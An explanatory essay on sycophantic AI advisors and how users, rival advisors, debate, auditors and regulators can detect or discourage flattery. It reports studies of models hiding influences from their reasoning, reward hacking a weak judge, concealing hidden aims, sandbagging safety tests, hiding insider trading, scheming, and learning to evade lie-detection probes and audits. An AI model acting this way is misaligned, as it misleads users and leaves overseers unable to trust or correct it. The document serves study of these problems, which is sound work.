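An argument can be easy to check without showing how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues treat these as separate properties. In Kim and Lee's method, for example, the translator writes its argument after the solver has settled the answer. This does no harm with a maths problem, because a valid solution is valid however the model found it. But users can't verify a verdict on a business plan, so they would want to know whether the model based it on the plan's merits or on their own enthusiasm.

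Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how well this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

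Later that year, the evaluation group METR got a more encouraging result with hints that took several steps to use. The models almost always wrote those steps down. The two findings are compatible, because written reasoning is most revealing when the model can't reach the answer without it. A model can agree with a user without working anything out, so flattery is the influence that written reasoning is most likely to omit.

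The percentages may be quite different for newer models. The reasoning can still be useful when it mentions an influence, for example if a model writes that the user seems attached to the plan and then softens its verdict. But if the reasoning discusses only the plan's merits, the user can't conclude that nothing else influenced the verdict. Some products also show only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out any mention of an influence.

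### Asking again with the opposite opinion

The Anthropic researchers detected the influence of a hint by comparing answers with and without it, and users can do something similar. Cheng and Reshidi open their paper with two invented conversations about intermittent fasting. One user suggests that science supports it, and the assistant calls the evidence encouraging. The other suggests it is a fad, and the assistant agrees there is reason to be sceptical. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, so the flattery is visible only when the two are compared.

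To run this test on a business plan, the user starts three new conversations with the same plan and facts, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. The user writes that the plan seems strong in the first, writes that it seems weak in the second, and gives no opinion in the third. Comparing the first two answers with the third shows which of them moved. Asking for a number, such as the chance that the business will survive two years, works best because the tone of an answer can change while the verdict stays the same. A model's answers also vary at random, so each version needs several runs.

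An honest advisor may give different answers to users with different opinions, because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose the advisor gives the plan a 60% chance of success before considering the user's opinion, and users in this position are right about their plans 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the advisor should say 69% to a user who thinks the plan is strong and 50% to one who thinks it is weak, so a gap of 19 points would be honest. On a question like the evidence for fasting, where the user has no special knowledge, the gap should be close to zero. The user can also ask the advisor to set their opinion aside, which removes this reason for a gap.

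Matching verdicts are much weaker evidence that an advisor is honest than conflicting verdicts are that it is a pleaser. The pleasers in the running example praise every plan, so they would always pass this test. Suppose instead that half of the pleasers praise everything and the other half usually echo the user, giving the same verdict in both conversations only 20% of the time. Honest advisors give the same verdict 95% of the time. Matching verdicts then raise the chance that the advisor is honest from 60% to 70%, while conflicting verdicts lower it to 16%.

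Two variations can catch some of the pleasers that pass. The user can present the plan as a competitor's, which removes the most obvious reason to praise it. The user can also submit a plan with a serious flaw they already know about and see whether the advisor mentions it. These tests are easy to predict, so a company could train its model to do well on all of them, but a model that gave the same verdict whatever the user's opinion would be less sycophantic in that respect. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because all the answers come from the same model and a mistake that doesn't depend on the user's opinion will appear in every one.

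## Asking several advisors

A second advisor may not share the first one's mistakes, and it may gain by pointing out something the first one left out. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how much the advisors' information and incentives differ.

### How much two opinions are worth

Averaged over honest advisors and pleasers, an advisor in the running example praises 94% of good plans and 46% of bad ones. If a user asks two independent advisors and both praise the plan,

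P(good | both praise) = 0.94² / (0.94² + 0.46²) ≈ 0.81.

A user who requires 75% confidence can act on this, but could not act on the 67% that praise from one advisor gives.

Disagreement is even more informative. Only honest advisors criticise, so if one advisor praises the plan and the other criticises it, the plan is 19% likely to be good. The advisor that praised it is 21% likely to be honest, compared with 43% if the user had asked nobody else. A second advisor can therefore give the user reason to doubt a pleaser before anyone knows how the plan turns out.

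Real advisors are rarely independent. Two apps can run on the same model, and companies train different models on similar text and ratings. In the table below, advisors of the same type are either both honest or both pleasers, and honest advisors with the same errors misjudge the same plans. Each figure is the chance that a plan is good after both advisors praise it.

| | Independent errors | Same errors |
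|---|---|---|
| Independent types | 81% | 79% |
| Same type | 69% | 67% |

Sharing a type is a much bigger problem than sharing errors. Honest advisors misjudge only one plan in ten, so the main risk to the user is that both advisors are pleasers. Before either has spoken, the chance of that is 16% if their types are independent and 40% if they share a type.

Asking more copies of the same model doesn't help, even if their errors are independent, because the copies are either all honest or all pleasers. Ten honest copies would all praise a good plan only 35% of the time. So if all ten praise a plan, they are 79% likely to be pleasers, and the chance that the plan is good falls to 60%.

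### How alike language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would have produced 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but this pattern gives little reason to expect newer models' mistakes to be more independent.

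Shared mistakes also make one model a poor check on another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. According to Bauer, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Bauer also cites a 2026 audit of eighteen models from six families, which concluded that choosing checkers that look varied does not make them independent.

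These studies measured mistakes on questions with known answers, so they bear mainly on the columns of the table. There is less evidence on whether models share a tendency to flatter, which matters more. Cheng and colleagues found that the tendency is common, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that its strength varies widely between models. A user who wants a second opinion would do well to pick a model known for disagreeing, not just one from another company.

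### Rivals with similar and opposite aims

The calculations above treat each advisor's behaviour as fixed. Krishna and Morgan (1999) asked in *A Model of Expertise* what happens when advisors react to each other. They added a second advisor to Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the user wants to invest an amount equal to the plan's quality, a number between 0 and 1. Both advisors know the quality exactly, and the second hears the first one's report before giving its own.

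In one of their examples, both advisors want the user to invest too much, one by 0.025 and the other by 0.11. The table shows the user's average squared error as a share of what it would be without advice.

| Whom the user asks | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| The less biased advisor | 10% |
| The more biased advisor | 40% |
| Both, with neither aware of the other | 10% |
| Both, with each aware of the other and both reports affecting the decision | 30% at best |

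The second advisor makes things worse because it also benefits when the first exaggerates a little, so it has no reason to object. The user can then rely only on vaguer reports. Krishna and Morgan prove that adding a more biased advisor with the same leaning never helps in this setting, as long as better plans never receive less money. The user should ask only the less biased one.

Advisors with opposite leanings can keep each other honest. Suppose an enthusiast wants the user to invest 0.12 too much, and a cautious advisor wants the user to invest too little. The cautious advisor reports first. The user follows that report unless the enthusiast then names a figure at least 0.24 higher, in which case the user follows the enthusiast.

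Suppose a plan has a quality of 0.50. If the cautious advisor reports 0.50, the enthusiast can accept it or push the user up to 0.74. The enthusiast's ideal is 0.62, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by objecting. If the cautious advisor reports 0.45, the enthusiast can push the user to 0.69, which it prefers to 0.45. The cautious advisor's understatement would then lead to a larger investment than the truth would have.

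With this arrangement, the user learns the exact quality of any plan below 0.76. Above that, the enthusiast would have to name a figure higher than 1 to object, so the user learns only that the plan is among the best. About 1% of the error remains, compared with 42% when the user asks the enthusiast alone. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with rebuttals can reveal the exact quality of every plan.

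The result holds only if the user knows both biases, and it fails if both advisors are so biased that each would always push for the highest or the lowest investment. For AI advisors, the weakest assumption is that their biases are opposed. If two chatbots both earn approval by encouraging the user, they are in the same position as the two advisors in the table.

If the user asks the two separately and acts on the lower figure, neither advisor gains by exaggerating alone. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the biases point the same way. But Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that full revelation on a single scale breaks down if advisors have even a tiny chance of being mistaken. When two truthful reports differ because of a mistake, the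 lower one is as likely to be wrong as the higher one, so the user has no reason to prefer it.

### Questions with several parts

Battaglini's more hopeful main result concerns decisions with more than one part. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate it with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants to overspend on education and another on the military. The policymaker can ask the first analyst only about the military and the second only about education, then give healthcare the rest. Each analyst reports truthfully because the report affects only an item on which the analyst and the policymaker agree.

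Someone opening a café could do the same by asking an advertising agency how much rent to pay and a letting agent how much to spend on advertising. An advisor doesn't have to be neutral about any single item, because the user can ask about a combination of items on which the advisor is neutral. In geometric terms, each advisor reports only in the direction at right angles to its bias. Battaglini's published version (2002) states that full revelation is then possible in almost all cases, however large the conflict of interest.

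The construction assumes no limit on what the right answer could be, but a budget usually has one. The two analysts' reports together might call for more money than the policymaker has. The policymaker then has to choose some response, and an analyst might send an impossible figure to get that response. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the range is limited and the analysts have large biases in sufficiently different directions, no equilibrium reveals everything. Full revelation is still possible when the biases are small.

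The method also needs the two biases to point in different directions. If both advisors earn approval by praising the café's location, menu and prices, the user can't assign either of them a subject on which it is neutral.

### Whether competition can make up for bias

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extended the idea to any number of AI advisors, each of which can hold a conversation with the user. As in Bayesian persuasion, each company commits to how its model will respond, and the user knows these rules. No advisor has to share the user's interests. The condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' payoffs comes close to the user's own:

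*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* ≈ *u*.

Here *u* is the user's payoff, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the advisors' payoffs, *c* is any constant, and *ε* is the largest gap between the two sides. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. In one example, several drug companies offer models that advise doctors. Each model's payoff depends on patients getting good treatment, but also on doctors choosing its own company's drugs. Averaging over all the companies cancels out the favouritism and leaves only the interest in good treatment.

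Collina and colleagues prove three main results about equilibria, in which no company can gain by changing its own model's behaviour:

- If a perfect advisor, which shared all the user's interests, could lead the user to the best action, the user's payoff is within 2*ε* of what that advisor would achieve.
- A user who simply states their beliefs truthfully, and usually but not always picks the option that looks best, also does nearly as well as possible. This requires longer conversations, and enough overlap between what the user and the advisors know.
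- A user who evaluates all the advisors and then uses only the best one gets within 2*ε* of what a perfect advisor would provide, with no further conditions on the information.

To prove the first result, suppose one company switched its model to the behaviour of a perfect advisor. In equilibrium no company gains by doing this, so the weighted average of the companies' gains is zero or less. That average is almost the same as the user's own gain, so the user couldn't gain much from the switch either and must already be close to the best outcome.

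Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt represented the user, and 100 reworded versions represented imperfect advisors. The best weighted combination of the 100 had a squared error 52% lower than the best single advisor's. In a test on film ratings, where the target was the average human rating, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single advisor. In small simulated markets of up to six advisors, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second advisor often improved the user's results substantially.

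These results show that varied errors can offset one another. Rewording a prompt produces errors in many directions, but training for approval pushes every advisor's errors in the same direction. Suppose each advisor wants what the user wants, but also gets an extra payoff of at least *β* whenever the user goes ahead with a plan. Every weighted average of these advisors also contains an extra payoff of at least *β*. The constant can offset half of it, so *ε* is at least *β*/2, and the theorems can't guarantee the user an outcome closer than *β* to the best one. That guarantee is useless if *β* is as large as what the user could lose on a bad plan.

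Adding a hundred more advisors with the same leaning would not reduce *β*, but adding one with the opposite leaning could. An example is a model run by a bank that loses money when the businesses it lends to fail. The theorems also assume that advisors care only about what the user does and what the facts are, so they don't cover an advisor that gains from the praise itself, whatever the user then does.

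### Debate as a way to create opposition

If no available advisor has an opposing interest, a developer can create one. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, with each rewarded only for winning. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and that optimising their arguments for persuasiveness helped the judges further. Other researchers found in 2024 that debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters could. A user who wants advice on a plan is closer to this second case, because they have already read the plan.

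Theorists have tried to design debates that the honest side wins even against an opponent with far more computing power. One obstacle is that a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in 2025 meant to reduce this risk. But Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that a dishonest side may still win if the judge makes systematic mistakes.

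Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker judge. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, and debate made no difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions failed together, we can't tell which matters more. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals had no measurable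 effect.

Debates between AI advisors can help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological topics, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In a comparison group that heard a single advisor argue for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Accuracy rose most, from 46% to 65%, when several people's verdicts were combined in a weighted vote. Debate helped only some AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Individual people were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate, so a user shouldn't rely on one when their savings are at risk.

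Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 people using debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Rewriting one side's speeches to include jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong early framing moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten speeches that swayed at least one AI judge, and only one side used the tricks, so the effect may be smaller when both sides argue as persuasively as they can.

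Debate may be more useful for training an advisor than for advising a user directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined after an early peak. Adding a critic trained to find fault kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing very long critiques, and the researchers had to limit them to 150 words.

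A user can hold a small debate by asking a second model to attack a plan that the first one praised. A model told to attack will also find fault with good plans, so its attack alone is no evidence that a plan is bad. The benefit depends on whether the user can tell real flaws from invented ones. In the running example, the first model praises 47 good plans and 23 bad ones in every 100 consultations. If the objections persuade the user to drop 60% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones, a plan that survives is 82% likely to be good. If the user drops good and bad plans at the same rate, the figure stays at 67%. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, makes its disagreement more informative, but a critic trained for approval might then agree too readily.

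### What competition for users rewards

Companies compete for users, who can leave after any answer they dislike. Suppose that users of both an honest advisor and a pleaser leave whenever they discover that their advisor praised a bad plan. They discover this for a fraction *d* of the bad plans it praised. A fraction *c* of users also leave after hearing criticism.

In 100 consultations, the pleaser praises 50 bad plans and loses 50*d* users. The honest advisor praises 5 bad plans and criticises 50 plans, so it loses 5*d* + 50*c*. It therefore keeps more users than the pleaser only if

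*c* < 0.9*d*.

If users discover a quarter of the failures, an honest advisor does better than a pleaser as long as fewer than 22.5% of criticised users leave. Users often discover failures in computer code at once, so an honest advisor can annoy many of them and still do better. But they may never find out whether advice on replying to an angry relative was bad, and then the pleaser does better even if users dislike criticism only slightly.

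Current evidence doesn't settle how large *c* is. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to a flattering model, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's rated such a model slightly less useful. Both results are self-reports, and people may behave differently when choosing which service to keep paying for. Chatbot Arena is closer to a real contest because its visitors vote between competing models' answers. They tended to favour answers that expressed agreement, even with invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

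More choice doesn't help buyers who can't judge what they receive. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, competition alone attracted more customers, but sellers treated serious problems inadequately even more often. Collina and colleagues' third theorem assumes that the user picks the advisor that actually leads to the best results. A hospital could come close to this by testing several models on past cases with known outcomes before signing a contract. Someone choosing a chatbot after a few pleasant conversations about their own plans has only those conversations to judge it by.

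## Third-party audits and inspection of the model

An auditor can run thousands of tests on an advisor, while a single user can run only a few. The auditor can also look inside the model and publish a verdict for every user. The value of that verdict depends on how rarely the auditor passes an advisor that just tells users what they want to hear.

Suppose an audit passes 95% of honest advisors and 20% of pleasers. For 100 advisors, the expected results are:

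| Advisor | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 57 | 3 |
| Pleaser | 8 | 32 |

An advisor that passes is 57/65 ≈ 88% likely to be honest, up from 60%. One that fails is 9% likely to be honest. If an advisor that has passed praises a plan, the plan is 81% likely to be good, so a user who requires 75% confidence can act on the praise.

Now suppose the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, who hopes for repeat business and passes 70% of pleasers. An advisor that passes is then only 67% likely to be honest, and a plan it praises is 70% likely to be good, so the user should again ignore its praise. With these numbers, an audit is useful to this user only if the auditor passes fewer than about 43% of pleasers.

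Users rarely know how strict an auditor is. A user who thinks the strict and the lenient auditor are equally likely should believe that an advisor that passes has a 76% chance of being honest, and that a plan it praises has just under a 75% chance of being good. Doubt about the auditor can make even a strict audit useless to the user, so the auditor also needs a way to be credible.

### Certifiers that profit by revealing little

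An auditor can be uninformative without lying. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied certifiers that discover a seller's quality and then choose what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

For example, suppose AI models are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, depending on how honest they are, with every value equally likely. A certifier gives the same certificate to every company that pays. If buyers assume that an uncertified model is worthless, each company will pay up to 50 for the certificate, because certified models are worth 50 on average. Every company buys it, so buyers can't use it to tell which models are more honest.

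If the certifier published each model's exact value instead, companies with poor models would not pay. Its most profitable fee would be 25. A company whose model is worth 50 would then get 25 with a certificate (50 − 25) and 25 without one (the average value of uncertified models). Only companies with models in the better half would apply, so the certifier would earn an average of 12.5 per model instead of 50. For the same reason, a badge that reads "independently tested for sycophancy" may be more profitable than one that includes a score.

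One advantage of vague certificates is that companies gain less by bribing the certifier. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds that a certificate must reveal something to give companies a reason to invest in quality. In some cases, a deliberately noisy certificate keeps the certifier honest and leads to more investment than full disclosure would.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about credit rating agencies, which assess how likely a bond is to default. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule, but rating agencies don't, and have only their reputation to lose. The company issuing the bond pays the agency, usually only if the company allows the rating to be published, so it can refuse a rating it dislikes and try another agency.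 In 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors understand this conflict of interest and others take ratings at face value. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer two chances at a good rating. Over a broad range of conditions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are more trusting investors, when failures are less likely to expose them, and when the issuer is a large or regular client.

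An AI company could shop for audits in the same way. Suppose it can commission several independent audits like the strict one above and publish only a pass:

| Audits commissioned | Pleasers that pass at least one | Chance that an advisor showing a pass is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 88% |
| 2 | 36% | 81% |
| 5 | 67% | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 63% |

A user who sees one certificate can't tell which row applies. If the company had to publish every audit it commissioned, two passes out of two would make the advisor 97% likely to be honest. Bolton and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure for this reason. They also recommend that issuers pay before they learn the rating. This removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, but issuers still have a reason to shop around. Since an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, they suggest that regulators also oversee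 its methods.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested reforms of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and they chose and paid the auditor. Auditors already needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. Even so, many were probably not taking all the measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit and proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000.

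The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant. Repeat readings put the figure at 59%. Auditors' false readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious:

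| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, and the reforms cut such reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the reformed system. Plants in the reformed group also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

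Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings alone, for example, would be a weak deterrent, because an auditor known for leniency would still attract more clients. The regulator could also punish the plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An AI audit that leads to no penalty might change auditors' reports without changing the models.

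Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a second auditor can test an identical copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from week to week. Suppose an auditor gains 1 by passing a pleaser, and a repeat check always exposes the false pass. To deter false passes, the auditor's loss when caught has to be at least 5 if 20% of audits get a repeat check, but just over 1 is enough if every audit gets one.

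### Tests that would not work on a person

An auditor can repeat a test on a language model as often as needed, because the model doesn't remember earlier conversations unless the company gives it a memory of them. A human adviser would notice if an auditor asked the same question a thousand times.

A track record needs about 125 known results to expose the subtle liar that praises one in ten of the plans it thinks are bad. An auditor can instead write plans with a fatal flaw, and so know the right verdict in advance. Of 1,000 such plans, an honest advisor would mistakenly praise about 100, while the liar would praise about 190. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 30.

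However, an honest advisor with poorer judgement might also praise 190 of the plans. To tell this advisor from a flatterer, the auditor can submit each plan twice and change one detail, such as whether the plan belongs to the user or to a stranger. Poor judgement affects both versions equally. If the model praises 190 of the plans when they are presented as the user's own and 100 when they are presented as a stranger's, the difference comes from ownership. This is a larger and better controlled form of the reversed-opinion test that users can try themselves. The auditor can also vary the user's age, mood or profession, or the length of the conversation, to find out where the flattery appears.

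Models may behave differently when they detect a test, which is one reason for auditors to examine their internal workings as well as their answers.

### Reading a model's activations

While a language model processes text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for signs of lying in these numbers with a probe, which is usually a simple weighted sum:

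score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *c*.

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations. Researchers record them while the model makes true statements and while it makes false ones on instruction. They then choose the weights *w* and the constant *c* so that the false statements score high and the true ones score low. On new text, a high score suggests that the model is stating something it does not hold to be true.

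In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported results for probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The test cases included a model hiding insider trading from its manager and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Apollo still considered the probes too unreliable as a defence against deception.

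If lies are rare, most of the probe's alarms will be false. In 1,000 answers containing one lie, the probe will probably flag the lie and about 10 honest answers. An auditor has an easier task than a user checking one answer, because the auditor can compare how often the probe flags different models' answers. The probe would flag nearly 6% of answers from a model that lied in 5% of them, compared with 1% from a model that never lied.

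Those figures hold only if the probe works as well on the advice under audit as on the original test cases. Liars' Bench, published later in 2025, contains more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. Flattery could be one of the harder kinds to detect, since calling a weak plan "promising" is less clearly false than stating a wrong date. And if training has led a model to sincerely overrate its users' plans, a probe can't detect a lie because the model believes what it says.

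A probe can also stop working if developers use it in training. Cundy and Gleave tested this in 2025 by letting a lie detector influence which answers a model learned to prefer. Some models became honest, while others learned to lie in ways the detector missed, with deception rates above 85% in the worst cases. The result depended partly on how many lies the detector caught to begin with. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists evasion of interpretability and auditing tools among the field's main unsolved problems. An auditor should therefore keep some probes secret from the company.

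### What access auditors get

Probes require access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that this access matters to auditors. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed preference models would score highly, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this aim. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only message it, failed.

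The hidden aim was an extreme form of approval-seeking, so the result is directly relevant to advisors trained for approval. But the training data included documents describing the preference models' supposed biases, which gave the successful teams a clue that auditors might not have in a real audit.

Most public tests of sycophancy use only the access that any customer has. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, challenged three models' answers on mathematics and medicine and counted how often the answers changed. The models changed their answers in 58% of all cases, but they moved to the right answer in 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in only 15%. An auditor who counted every change would therefore report a problem about four times as large as one who counted only the harmful changes. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that followed a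 conference of more than 100 participants, warns that the results of tests of a model's values can vary greatly with simple design choices. It also recommends keeping tests secure so that developers can't game them.

Companies also test their own models. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update. In August 2025, it reported that its models' sycophancy score had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. Outsiders could not repeat the measurement because OpenAI had not published the test.

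In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Each company could query the other's models through the ordinary programming interface, with some external safeguards switched off, but could not inspect their internals. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from both companies, except OpenAI's o3. In the more extreme cases, models first resisted a simulated user's apparent delusions and later encouraged them. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. It also has a reason to be lenient if it expects to be tested in return, and each company could choose whether to take part again.

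In 2025 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice when it released the finished model, and said it had largely fixed the problem. This is some evidence that Apollo does not approve every model it tests, although Anthropic controlled both Apollo's access to the model and the publication of its advice.

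METR, another evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access. When it assessed GPT-5, OpenAI gave it some of the model's reasoning and confidential information about how the model was trained. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve METR's report. An auditor that gets deeper access on such terms may learn more but be less free to publish what it learns.

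Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested leading models before release, under voluntary agreements. They concentrated on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so users have learned little about flattery from their work. Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because anyone who copies a model's weights has stolen the product. Song and colleagues call for secure facilities where auditors could examine a model thoroughly without being able to take it away.

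### What regulators require

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, normally calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions. The code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which it defines as strategic manipulation of large populations or important decision makers. That definition probably doesn't cover everyday flattery about a business plan.

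A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and what part outside evaluators play. It does not require an independent audit of whether a model flatters its users.

American state officials have asked for exactly that. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. The letter followed several deaths that the officials linked to conversations with chatbots. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the requests on sycophantic and delusional outputs. Companies should:

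- allow independent audits that state and federal regulators can review
- let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release without retaliation
- commit publicly to releasing the results of safety tests
- prepare documented procedures for recalling a model.

The letter's force came from the attorneys general's argument that sycophantic outputs may already break state laws, including those against deceptive practices and defective products. The letter itself created no new legal duty. At least eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI responded that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so.

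The cases concern dangerous conversations, often with children, more than inflated praise. They could still expose more than a voluntary audit, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and test results.

The most recent international promise is the Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards, backed by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers make a weaker commitment to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough.

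Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. This would make it easier to compare models and harder to hide a bad result by choosing an unusual test. The declaration is mainly about misuse and loss of control and does not mention sycophancy. It also sets no deadlines or penalties. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power.

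None of these measures includes the main reforms from Gujarat, where someone other than the audited company chose the auditor, paid the fee and arranged repeat checks.

### Proving which model gave the answer

A company could submit an honest model for audit and serve users a different one. It might do so innocently, for example by switching to a compressed version to save computing power. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models with the originals. Eleven of the services gave measurably different patterns of answers.

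To check whether a public service is running the original model, a tester posing as an ordinary user can send the same prompts to both, collect several answers to each, and test whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same source. This is cheap enough that an auditor who keeps a copy of the audited model could do it every day. However, it can miss small differences or a substitution that affects only a few users.

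Cryptography can give stronger evidence that an answer came from the audited model. The auditor computes a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of them. The company then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which shows, without revealing the weights, that a model with this hash produced it. Faking such a proof is computationally infeasible.

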